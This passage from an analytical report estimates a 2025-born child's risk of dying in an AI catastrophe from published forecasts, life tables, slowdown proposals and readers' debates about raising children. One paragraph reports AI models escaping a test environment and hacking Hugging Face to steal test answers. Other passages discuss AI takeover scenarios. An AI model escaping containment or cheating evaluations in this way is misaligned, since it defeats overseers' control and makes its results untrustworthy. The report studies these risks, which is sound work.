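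Those chances must also depend on why a ban failed. If governments could not agree on one because they were racing each other, they would probably oversee dangerous systems poorly too. Lowering the moderate optimist's chance of successful oversight from 50% to 20% raises the risk from 6.25% to 10% (own arithmetic).

Cappelen and colleagues use the table to argue that dismissing the risk takes a lot of confidence. Someone who gives an 80% chance that a scientific barrier or a ban will stop extremely powerful AI must still give alignment and oversight a combined 75% chance of success to keep the risk at 5%. They consider the strong optimist's numbers unreasonable because each way of surviving faces difficulties. A ban is difficult because people disagree about the danger, AI is profitable, and rivals may continue if one country or company stops.

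Their probabilities are for survival over a few thousand years, so they cannot be used directly for a child. A ban with a 0.1% chance of collapsing each year would have a 93% chance of lasting 75 years but only a 14% chance of lasting 2,000 (own arithmetic). Small yearly failures of oversight would also add up to much less over one lifetime. The event they count is also slightly different because it includes a future in which people survive but can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives.

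### Accidents that lead to restrictions

An accident could persuade governments to act when arguments had not. Cappelen and colleagues point to the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships, and to the nuclear accidents that made reactors harder to build. But car crashes kill more than a million people a year, and cars have not been banned. They think an AI accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if developers could not easily have prevented it by adjusting the system. Larger accidents are less likely to happen, though, so the most probable route to a ban may be an accident of moderate size.

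Cappelen and colleagues illustrate the importance of accidents with a scenario. In 2030, safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible has happened, governments let development continue, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the first AI had destroyed the city, people might have banned the research that led to the second. The authors recommend preparing to use any accident or near miss to win restrictions, but they do not conclude that people should let accidents happen.

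To include accidents in the calculation, a forecaster has to estimate how much one would raise the chance of a response. An accident is also evidence about how dangerous AI is. Suppose that transformative AI is certain to arrive, that q is 10% without a response, and that a response would halve it. Without an accident, a response has a 20% chance; after one, it has a 60% chance. If the accident revealed nothing new about the technology, it would lower the risk from 9% to 7%. But if it also showed that AI was harder to control than people had thought, and raised q without a response to 15%, the risk would rise to 10.5% (own arithmetic):

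0.60 × 7.5% + 0.40 × 15% = 10.5%

A parent could therefore have good reason to be more worried after an accident, even if governments responded strongly to it.

LEAP's experts thought a deadly or very costly AI-driven event was more likely than not by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that panelists most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors AI introduced into critical infrastructure. An infrastructure failure might do little to bring about a ban, because companies could blame an operator or fix the specific fault.

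A smaller incident in 2026 did have political effects. Two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). In early September, state legislators cited AI agents that had hacked real companies and called such behaviour a "warning shot to us all" (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated such incidents, according to Fortune (2026), but both were also said to be working on more powerful models. This suggests that even incidents without deaths can prompt a response, though this one fell far short of a ban.

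### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can affect the risk if enough people believe it. Suppose the risk would be 20% if everyone thought AI was safe, and that each percentage point of risk the public believes in leads to precautions that lower the actual risk by half a point. If b is the risk that people believe in, the actual risk is:

R = 20% − 0.5 × b

If everyone believes a forecast of 20%, the actual risk falls to 10%, which makes the forecast wrong. If everyone believes a forecast of 10%, the actual risk is 15%. Only a forecast of about 13.3% remains correct once people react to it (own arithmetic).

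Ord's 10% estimate assumes that people will take the danger seriously. If readers find 10% tolerable and leave the problem to others, the efforts he was counting on may never happen. Someone who treats his estimate as a worst case, and then lowers it because they are sure society will respond, counts that response twice.

Warnings can also increase the risk, because a government that believes transformative AI is close may try harder to build it first. After the warnings of September 2026, President Trump urged companies to continue development to keep the United States ahead of China, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. This effect would make the number in front of b in the formula above smaller, or even reverse its sign.

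Forecasts are hard to judge afterwards because they can change what society does. If a warning leads to restrictions and no catastrophe follows, people may conclude that the danger was never real. The absence of a catastrophe would be some evidence for that, but it is also what they would see if the restrictions had worked.

### Restrictions on releasing models

In LEAP's ninth wave, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. The experts gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Panelists who expected early restrictions noted that Anthropic had already chosen to withhold its Mythos model and that the EU would gain new powers in August 2026. Those who expected later restrictions thought voluntary restraint would make government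 action less necessary.

On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. This did not count as the event the panel was asked about, because the models were already public. Nolan reports that officials later forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. That is closer to the event in question, so the panel's 50% estimate may already be too low.

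It would be a mistake to use this 50% as the chance of a response that delays transformative AI and halves the conditional risk, because a company that can't release a model may still be able to use it to build the next one. One of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype that the company never intended to release, so a restriction on releases would not have stopped it. Using the 50% this way in the earlier example would lower the total from 6.7% to about 5.9%.

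A commentator in Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) favours limited controls of this kind. Investment and research would continue, but new models would have to pass safety tests before release, as new drugs do. This could lower q somewhat by reducing misuse by the public. It would hardly change F, because a laboratory could develop transformative AI without releasing it.

### Proposals to slow development

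On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, in which AI systems help build their successors. The signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want the option of one.

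The statement therefore leaves the arrival dates and the conditional risk unchanged for now. If governments develop the tools, an effective response would become more likely later. A treaty needs a way to check that rivals are complying, and without one a forecaster might give a coordinated slowdown a 10% chance instead of 30%. In the example above, raising that chance from 10% to 30% lowers the lifetime risk from about 7.6% to 6.7% (own arithmetic).

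Amodei made more specific proposals on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists them:

- Companies would assess the risks before training advanced models or using them internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
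- Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a stronger one.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

The waiting period would have little direct effect on a child's lifetime risk. If it applied to five successive models, it would add 10 to 15 months. A one-year delay lowers the risk in the no-response example only from 8% to about 7.9%. If developers used that year to cut the conditional risk from 10% to 8%, the lifetime risk would fall to about 6.4% (own arithmetic). The benefit of the proposals therefore depends almost entirely on how people use the extra time. If Bostrom is right that safety research is most productive once the dangerous system exists, a few months at that stage could be as useful as years of earlier delay.

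Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, according to passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The blogger Zvi, who wrote that commentary, thinks even Anthropic's precautions are badly inadequate, and that its attempt to set a good example also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. In futures where the proposals become law, Amodei might put q near zero, while Zvi would still consider it high.

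Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence permanently instead. A ban that held would bring F close to zero, at least for superintelligence. A temporary ban would mainly reduce the risk during childhood. Delaying every arrival date in the no-response example by 18 years would remove all risk before the child turned 18 but lower the lifetime risk only from 8% to 7.2%, unless people used the time to make AI safer (own arithmetic).

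### Why the response may not come

Critics of a slowdown disagree about who should act. After Amodei first called for one in September, David Sacks, the chair of President Trump's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, replied that Anthropic and OpenAI lead the industry and can slow down without anyone's permission. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes him saying that if they refuse, their campaign will look like "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that favour their own companies. He prefers to hold companies liable for the harm their products cause. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that strict liability rules take effect in Europe on 9 December.

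Sacks is right that the companies can do something alone. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. But a company with only a few months' lead cannot slow down for long before a rival catches up. For this reason, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would prefer that everyone slow down but none wants to be the only one. Liability might make companies more careful about smaller accidents, but nobody could sue after human extinction.

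China presents the same difficulty between countries. Sacks thinks it is very unlikely to join a global agreement and would race ahead if American companies paused. According to Observer, China has voiced concern that American calls for a slowdown are a coordinated attempt to stop it from catching up. If he is right, some responses could increase the risk. Suppose that the 30% chance of a response consists of a 20% chance of the agreement described earlier and a 10% chance of an American pause that lets a less careful developer take the lead. If the pause leaves the arrival dates unchanged but raises the conditional risk to 15%, the risk in that branch is 12%, and the overall risk is about 7.5% instead of 6.7%:

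0.70 × 8.0% + 0.20 × 3.7% + 0.10 × 12.0% ≈ 7.5%

That is still slightly below the 8% risk with no response. The American pause would cancel out the agreement's benefit only if the two were about equally likely.

Domestic politics also make the timing of a response uncertain. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster after the November elections. But Trump opposes binding regulation, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. With 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, the Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House. Wiblin expects narrower measures, such as protecting AI models from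 theft and restricting chip exports to China, to attract enough support from both parties.

The chance of a strong American response may therefore be lower before Trump's term ends in January 2029 than afterwards. This matters a great deal if the AI Futures Project's dates are right, since the most dangerous stage could come before then. LEAP's dates would probably leave time for several more elections. Using a single 30% chance of a response for all arrival dates ignores this difference. If a response is less likely when AI arrives early, the conditional risk is higher for early arrivals, even if the technology is no more dangerous in 2028 than in 2048.

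## A full calculation for a child born in 2025

Calculating a child's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe requires the risk of a catastrophe in each year, the chance of dying if one occurs (d) and the chance of still being alive when it does. Three sets of forecasts from 2026 provide enough numbers to do this. The risks below are given for the ends of 2035, 2043, 2065 and 2100, the years in which a child born in 2025 turns 10, 18, 40 and 75. All the risks by age are this report's own calculations.

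### LEAP's experts, step by step

The forecast from LEAP's eighth wave gives AGI about a 14% chance of arriving by 2035, 27% by 2043, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100, assuming, as before, that the probability is spread evenly between the forecast's known dates.

The panel did not estimate the risk of catastrophe conditional on AGI. The closest figure it gave is a 10% chance, under its rapid scenario, that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The calculation starts by assuming a 10% risk whatever year AGI arrives, with no delay between its arrival and any catastrophe.

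The 2022 tournament offers a rough guide to d. Extinction made up about a quarter of the risk its experts estimated for the same kind of event. If the other disasters killed a third of people on average, d would be about 50%, which is also Greenblatt's estimate for an AI takeover.

The calculation derives the child's chances of survival from the Social Security Administration's 2023 death rates. Bye and colleagues combine the separate tables for boys and girls by assuming 1,050 male births for every 1,000 female births.

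| Period | Chance that AGI arrives | Risk of catastrophe (× 10%) | Child still alive | Child dies in it (× 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–2035 | 14.3% | 1.43% | 99.3% | 0.71% |
| 2036–2043 | 13.0% | 1.30% | 99.2% | 0.64% |
| 2044–2065 | 32.7% | 3.27% | 97.8% | 1.60% |
| 2066–2100 | 20.0% | 2.00% | 87.1% | 0.87% |
| Total | 80.0% | 8.00% | | 3.8% |

Adding the first two rows gives the risk by age 18, about 1.4%.

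### The summit respondents

The AI safety leaders surveyed before the February 2026 summit expected AGI much sooner. According to *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the median respondent gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2030 and 50% by 2033. AGI here meant AI that could do more than 90% of all jobs, including physical ones. One respondent would have given dates one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone, so dangerous AI might come somewhat before AGI as defined here.

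The calculation uses Scott Alexander's 75% date of 2045, because the organisers did not ask for one and his median is nearly the same. It also assumes a 95% chance of arrival by 2100. The resulting probability of arrival is 54% by 2035, 71% by 2043 and 82% by 2065.

Dividing the respondents' 25% risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment by that 95% gives, as before, a conditional risk of about 26%. Because the 25% is an overall risk, the total for 2100 is an input, and the calculation only divides it among the parts of the child's life. It also treats the whole 25% as risk from AI, although the question covered other causes too. With Greenblatt's 50% for d, about half of that risk is a risk of death.

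### Scott Alexander's forecast

Alexander published a nearly complete set of inputs on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026. He gave AGI, which he defines as AI able to do 90% of knowledge work jobs, a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He expects the danger to peak some time after AGI arrives, and his forecast focuses on a later "point of no return", after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. An AI could pass this point by becoming able to kill everyone at once, or by controlling so much of the economy and government that people could no longer change course.

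He thinks this probably requires either widely used AI that is smarter than the best human experts, or an even more powerful superintelligence in narrower use. He gives a 25% chance that the gap after AGI is under 3 years, 50% that it is under 10, and 75% that it is under 50. He calls these numbers a hand-wavey combination of his other estimates.

The gap is a lag, so the calculation has to go through the arrival dates one group at a time. If AGI arrives by the end of 2027, there is about a 54% chance of passing the point of no return by the end of 2043. The chance is 51% for arrival between 2028 and 2034, and 23% for arrival between 2035 and 2045, which includes some arrivals after the child turns 18. Each group has a 25% probability:

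0.25 × (54% + 51% + 23%) = 32%

The same method gives 19% by 2035, 51% by 2065 and 68% by 2100. His forecast is incomplete, so these figures rely on two guesses. The first is that AGI has a 15% chance of arriving between 2046 and 2100 and a 10% chance of arriving later or never. The second is that the longest quarter of the gaps last between 50 and 150 years.

The calculation does not reach 50% until about 2065, well after 2044, the sum of Alexander's two medians (2034 plus ten years). It is later because the gap can be decades longer than its median but at most ten years shorter. The calculation assumes that the length of the gap does not depend on when AGI arrives. If later AGI always came with a longer gap, the medians could be added, and the chance by the end of 2043 would be close to 50%. Alexander's most likely single scenario has AGI in 2031 and the point of no return around the late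 2030s or early 2040s, so he may have such a link in mind.

He puts the chance that the first AIs past the point of no return want to eliminate humanity at 20%. It would be 50% if companies did only the safety work that ordinary business incentives encourage. If the AIs do not eliminate people, he sees a 30% chance that humanity permanently loses much of its potential in some other way, for example under a regime with abhorrent values or through a nuclear war on the way to superintelligence. The two add up as follows:

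0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 44%

For elimination, d is 100%. For the other losses it must be much lower, since many of them would leave people alive, so the calculation uses a guess of 25%. The calculation also dates deaths to the point of no return, although the killing might come years later.

### The risk by age

| | By 10 | By 18 | By 40 | By 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LEAP's experts:** AI kills over 10% of humanity | 1.4% | 2.7% | 6.0% | 8.0% |
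| Child dies in it | 0.7% | 1.4% | 3.0% | 3.8% |
| **Summit respondents:** extinction or disempowerment | 14.3% | 18.6% | 21.7% | 25.0% |
| Child dies in it | 7.1% | 9.3% | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| **Alexander:** AI able and wanting to eliminate humanity | 3.7% | 6.4% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Child dies in it | 3.7% | 6.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| **Alexander:** that or another permanent loss | 8.2% | 14.1% | 22.2% | 30.0% |
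| Child dies in it | 4.8% | 8.3% | 13.0% | 17.0% |
| **Death from all other causes since birth** | 0.7% | 0.9% | 4.0% | 31.1% |

The four events differ, so the rows for the child's death are easier to compare than the rows above them. By age 75, Alexander's broad event looks nearly four times as likely as LEAP's catastrophe, partly because his includes futures in which nobody is killed.

The summit respondents' figures imply almost seven times LEAP's risk of death by 18, but only about three times the risk by 75. The gap by 18 is larger because two differences multiply: on the summit's figures, AGI is 2.6 times as likely to have arrived by 2043 and 2.6 times as dangerous if it arrives. By 2100, the probability that AGI has arrived is 95% on the summit's figures and 80% on LEAP's, so nearly all of the remaining gap comes from the difference in how dangerous its arrival would be.

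### Which inputs move the answer

The next table starts from LEAP's figures, which give a 1.4% risk of death by age 18 and 3.8% by age 75, and changes one input at a time. The inputs are ordered by the gap between the lowest and highest risk they produce by age 75.

| Input | Values tried | Death by 18 | Death by 75 | Rank at 18 | Rank at 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional risk | 1% to 26% | 0.1–3.5% | 0.4–9.9% | 1 | 1 |
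| Chance of dying in the event | 25% to 90% | 0.7–2.4% | 1.9–6.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Dependence on date | Constant 10%, or 10% up to 2030 and 2.5% afterwards | 0.6–1.4% | 1.2–3.8% | 6 | 3 |
| Response | None, or a certain agreement that delays AGI ten years and halves the conditional risk | 0.3–1.4% | 1.8–3.8% | 4 | 4 |
| No arrival by 2100 | 40% to 5% | 1.0–1.6% | 2.9–4.5% | 7 | 5 |
| Lag | None, or a tenth of catastrophes at once, half within 20 years and all within 70 | 0.4–1.4% | 2.7–3.8% | 5 | 6 |
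| Median date, if AGI comes | 2060 to 2032 | 0.6–3.0% | 3.5–3.9% | 2 | 7 |

The median date falls from second place to last. Moving it from 2050 to 2032 adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the probability by age 75, and only because the child is more likely to be alive when an earlier catastrophe happens.

The order depends on how much each input can reasonably vary. The 1% for the conditional risk is the tournament superforecasters' estimate of extinction given AGI by 2070, and the 26% comes from the summit. A much wider range is also defensible. A reader commenting on the summit survey calculated that the middle 90% of the tournament's estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%, even without the seven people who answered zero. No plausible change to the dates could change a lifetime estimate that much.

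Dependence on date ranks third at age 75 mainly because the version in the table makes most arrivals safer. If the danger fell over time but still averaged 10% across all arrivals, the risk of catastrophe by 2100 would not change, and the risk during childhood would rise. Response and lag are also nearly tied at age 18.

The child's lifetime risk is proportional to both the conditional risk and the chance of dying in the event, so changes in the two compound. With a conditional risk of 1% and a 25% chance of dying, the lifetime risk is about 0.2%. With a conditional risk of 26% and a 90% chance of dying, it is about 18%. A parent who closely follows forecasts of when AGI will arrive but has no opinion on these two numbers knows little about the lifetime risk.

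Alexander's own figures give a similar result. Raising his chance of hostile AI from 20% to 50%, his estimate for ordinary corporate effort, would raise the risk of elimination by 2100 from 14% to 34%. A pause would have a smaller effect on the lifetime risk. His dates assume no international pause, but he gives a 40% chance that the United States and China agree to a well-designed one before the point of no return. He thinks it could delay that point by 20 to 50 years. A 30-year delay, even if it made AI no safer, would remove all the risk before the child turned 18. Given the 40% chance of a pause, this lowers the risk of elimination by age 18 from 6.4% to 3.9%, but the risk by age 75 only from 13.7% to 12.5%.

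A pause also carries risks. Alexander gives a 5% chance each that, over a 30-year pause, humanity destroys itself with bioweapons, destroys itself with nuclear weapons, or declines into oblivion. Multiplied by the 40% chance of a pause, the two weapon risks alone come to 4 percentage points, more than the 1.2 points that the delay saves by 2100. This comparison overstates the risk of pausing, because some of that danger would exist anyway. Alexander still thinks a pause would probably be worthwhile, partly because it might be shorter, and he calls pauses of around five years no-brainers. The 12.5% figure leaves out the main benefit for a child, which would come from alignment research done during the pause.

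### Comparison with direct forecasts

LEAP's panelists also forecast the risk directly, so the method can be checked against their answers. With a constant 10% and no lag, the calculation gives a risk of catastrophe of 0.7% by 2030, 4% by 2050 and 8% by 2100. In the ninth wave, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran, the experts' median forecasts for those years were 1%, 5% and 10% for rapid progress, and 0.08%, 1% and 2% for slow progress.

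The calculated figures seem too close to those of the rapid scenario. The dates the Forecasting Research Institute reported for the eighth wave imply only about a 7% chance of AGI by 2030, so the overall risk should be nearer the slow scenario, at least in the early years. The calculation gets the timing wrong because it applies the experts' 10% without a lag, which counts all of the risk on the day AGI arrives. That 10% describes a world that has had extremely capable AI for 70 years, and half of the risk comes after 2050.

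The lag in the table of inputs copies the pattern in the experts' rapid scenario. With this lag, the calculation gives 0.1% by 2030, 1.3% by 2050 and 5.9% by 2100. The 2100 figure is in the middle of the 4% to 8% range from weighting the scenarios by the panel's predicted votes. On this evidence, LEAP's experts see a risk of death for the child of about 0.4% by age 18 and 2.7% by age 75, lower than the 1.4% and 3.8% in the table by age. If later arrival is also safer, even these lower figures are too high.

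Alexander's overall probability of doom is 20%, well above the 13.7% calculated for elimination by 2100, mainly because his figure has no deadline. In about a third of the futures in the calculation, the world has not passed the point of no return by the time the child is 75. He makes the same point about pauses, writing that "p(doom) calculations don't give points for delay". Delay does lower the risk within one lifetime, so his 20% is not an estimate of the risk to a child.

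He considered lowering the 20% to 12% to allow for the 40% chance of a pause, but decided against it because he expects pauses mostly in futures that were already safer and thinks they would mainly postpone the danger. His unrounded estimates are a few points above 20% without a pause and a few points below it with the possibility of one, and he rounds both to 20%.

Another of his forecasts fits the calculation better. He gives a 40% chance that the world of 2100 looks like utopia to the people in it. The comparable figure here is 38%, which is the 68% chance of passing the point of no return by 2100 multiplied by the 56% chance of avoiding any permanent loss. The agreement is partly luck, since a world could be a utopia without having passed that point.

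The summit figures can be checked against another estimate only for the early years. An AI safety researcher called Buck, replying to the survey, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, and mostly agreed with Greenblatt about how many people would die. That implies roughly a 17% chance of death for the child by about age 11, more than twice the 7.1% that the median answers give by age 10. The survey's median hides high estimates like his, and nine of the 59 respondents put the risk by 2100 at 70% or more.

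### Ordinary mortality at the same ages

At 2023 US death rates, a newborn has about a 0.7% chance of dying before age 10 and a 0.9% chance before 18. Most of this risk falls in the first year, and by December 2026 a child born in 2025 has lived through all or most of that year. A child who reaches age 1 has under a 0.2% chance of dying from ordinary causes before 10 and about a 0.4% chance before 18.

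Even under LEAP's figures, AI is therefore a larger danger in childhood than all ordinary causes combined, and more than three times as large between the first birthday and 18. Under the summit respondents' figures, it is 24 times as large. With the lag that fits LEAP's direct forecasts, the risks from AI and ordinary causes are about equal. With a conditional risk of 1% and no lag, AI still adds about a third to the ordinary risk.

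Ordinary causes of death overtake AI as the child gets older. By 40, the risk of death from AI is 3.0% on LEAP's inputs, compared with 4.0% from everything else, and by 75 ordinary causes are about eight times as likely to have killed the child. If death rates keep falling, the ordinary risk by 75 drops from 31% to about 21%, which is still higher than the risk from AI on any of the three sets of inputs. On the summit respondents' inputs, the risk from AI grows by only three percentage points between 18 and 75, while the ordinary risk grows by 30.

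### Raising a child to adulthood

Nikola Jurkovic's essay *Mourning a life without AI* put the probability that AI kills everyone within 20 years above 50%, and he used that estimate to explain why he did not expect to raise a family. He defined having a family as raising children from birth to 18, which he wrote would be impossible if a catastrophe came within about 19 years.

His figures are consistent if his two-thirds chance of doom is conditional on superintelligence. With the summit's arrival dates, the chance of arrival by 2045 is 75%, and two thirds of that is 50%. None of the three sets of inputs gives a figure close to 50%. Including ordinary causes of death, the chance that a child born in 2025 reaches 18 is about 98% with LEAP's figures, 93% with Alexander's figures for elimination and 90% with the summit's.

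Nina, the reader who thought Jurkovic could very probably raise a family, argued that anyone whose risk over the period is below 50% can expect to see their children grow up. She added that even Jurkovic gave himself a 15% chance of doing so. His essay uses 15% only for the chance of utopia, in a thought experiment about a button that kills the person who presses it 60% of the time. If he did mean a 15% chance of raising children, he must have ruled out a normal family life in many futures where everyone survives. Half of all futures would have no extinction within 20 years, and a normal family life would be possible in fewer than a third of those. He had hoped to raise children "in a world similar to our own", which requires more than their survival.

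Another reader broke extinction by 2035 into steps to argue that it could not be so likely. The reader gave at most 75% for superintelligence by then on the current course, 80% for no major disruption, 90% for a failure to solve alignment and 90% for the AI then killing everyone. The product is 48.6%. *Mourning a life without AI* drew the objection that the first two probabilities are correlated and cannot be multiplied. They can be if the 75% assumes that nothing disrupts progress, as its wording suggests. The 48.6% limit is for 2035, so it does not conflict with Jurkovic's claim about 2045. The reader preferred values near 50% for each step, which would give about 6%, roughly an eighth of the limit. The higher values look like a concession to Jurkovic.

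Some replies accepted the high risk but denied that it mattered. One reader argued that about half of all children in history died before 15, so if a 50% risk were a good reason not to have children, nobody should have had any before industrial times. The figure is roughly right. Our World in Data puts the death rate at 40% for Sweden between 1750 and 1780, about 45% for France and about half for Bavaria, compared with as low as 0.2% in rich countries today.

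But for a family, a 50% chance of extinction differs from the historical 50% chance of a child dying. Couples then commonly had five, six or seven children. If each of six children had an independent 50% chance of dying, the chance of losing all of them was 1.6% (own arithmetic). With a 50% chance of extinction, the chance of losing all of them is 50%, however many there are. The historical comparison works better as an argument about whether a short life is worth living than about whether a couple can expect to raise a family.

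On that question, the readers disagreed about what to compare the number with. One, an antinatalist, thought it wrong to have a child whom the parents expect to die sooner than average, and argued that parents in the past did not expect this. Another replied that in an extinction the child would live about as long as every other child born that day. A third said they would rather have lived to age ten than never have existed.

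In *Raising children on the eve of AI* (February 2024), Julia Wise takes a position close to the third reader's, though she gives no probability of catastrophe. She thinks most children are having a good time by about the age of one, and that even 5, 10 or 20 more years would be very worthwhile for her own children. If that is right, the decision to have a child for the child's own sake depends on how likely the child is to get at least a few good years, not on whether the risk by 18 is 1% or 50%. Even on the summit's figures, a child born in 2025 has about a 92% chance of reaching ten.

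The probabilities matter more to how she raises her children. She keeps them in school, partly because she may be wrong about AI or its timing, and partly because she thinks they would not be happier at home. She also tries to live as though life might be short, travelling more even when it means the children miss lessons. Both choices make sense across a wide range of estimates, since a child who will probably grow up needs an education, and missing a few lessons does little harm.

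She acknowledges that her argument assumes death is the worst outcome, and she advises anyone undecided about having children to think harder about dystopia and torture. A parent who relies on her reasoning therefore also needs the probability of outcomes worse than death, which most forecasts of extinction leave out. Alexander's inputs imply about a 16% chance by 2100 of a permanent loss other than elimination (own arithmetic). That figure includes wars and pandemics as well as dictatorships, and he thinks life under a dictator made secure by superintelligence would probably be fine for most people. None of these forecasts includes an estimate of how much of the 16% would be worse than never being born.
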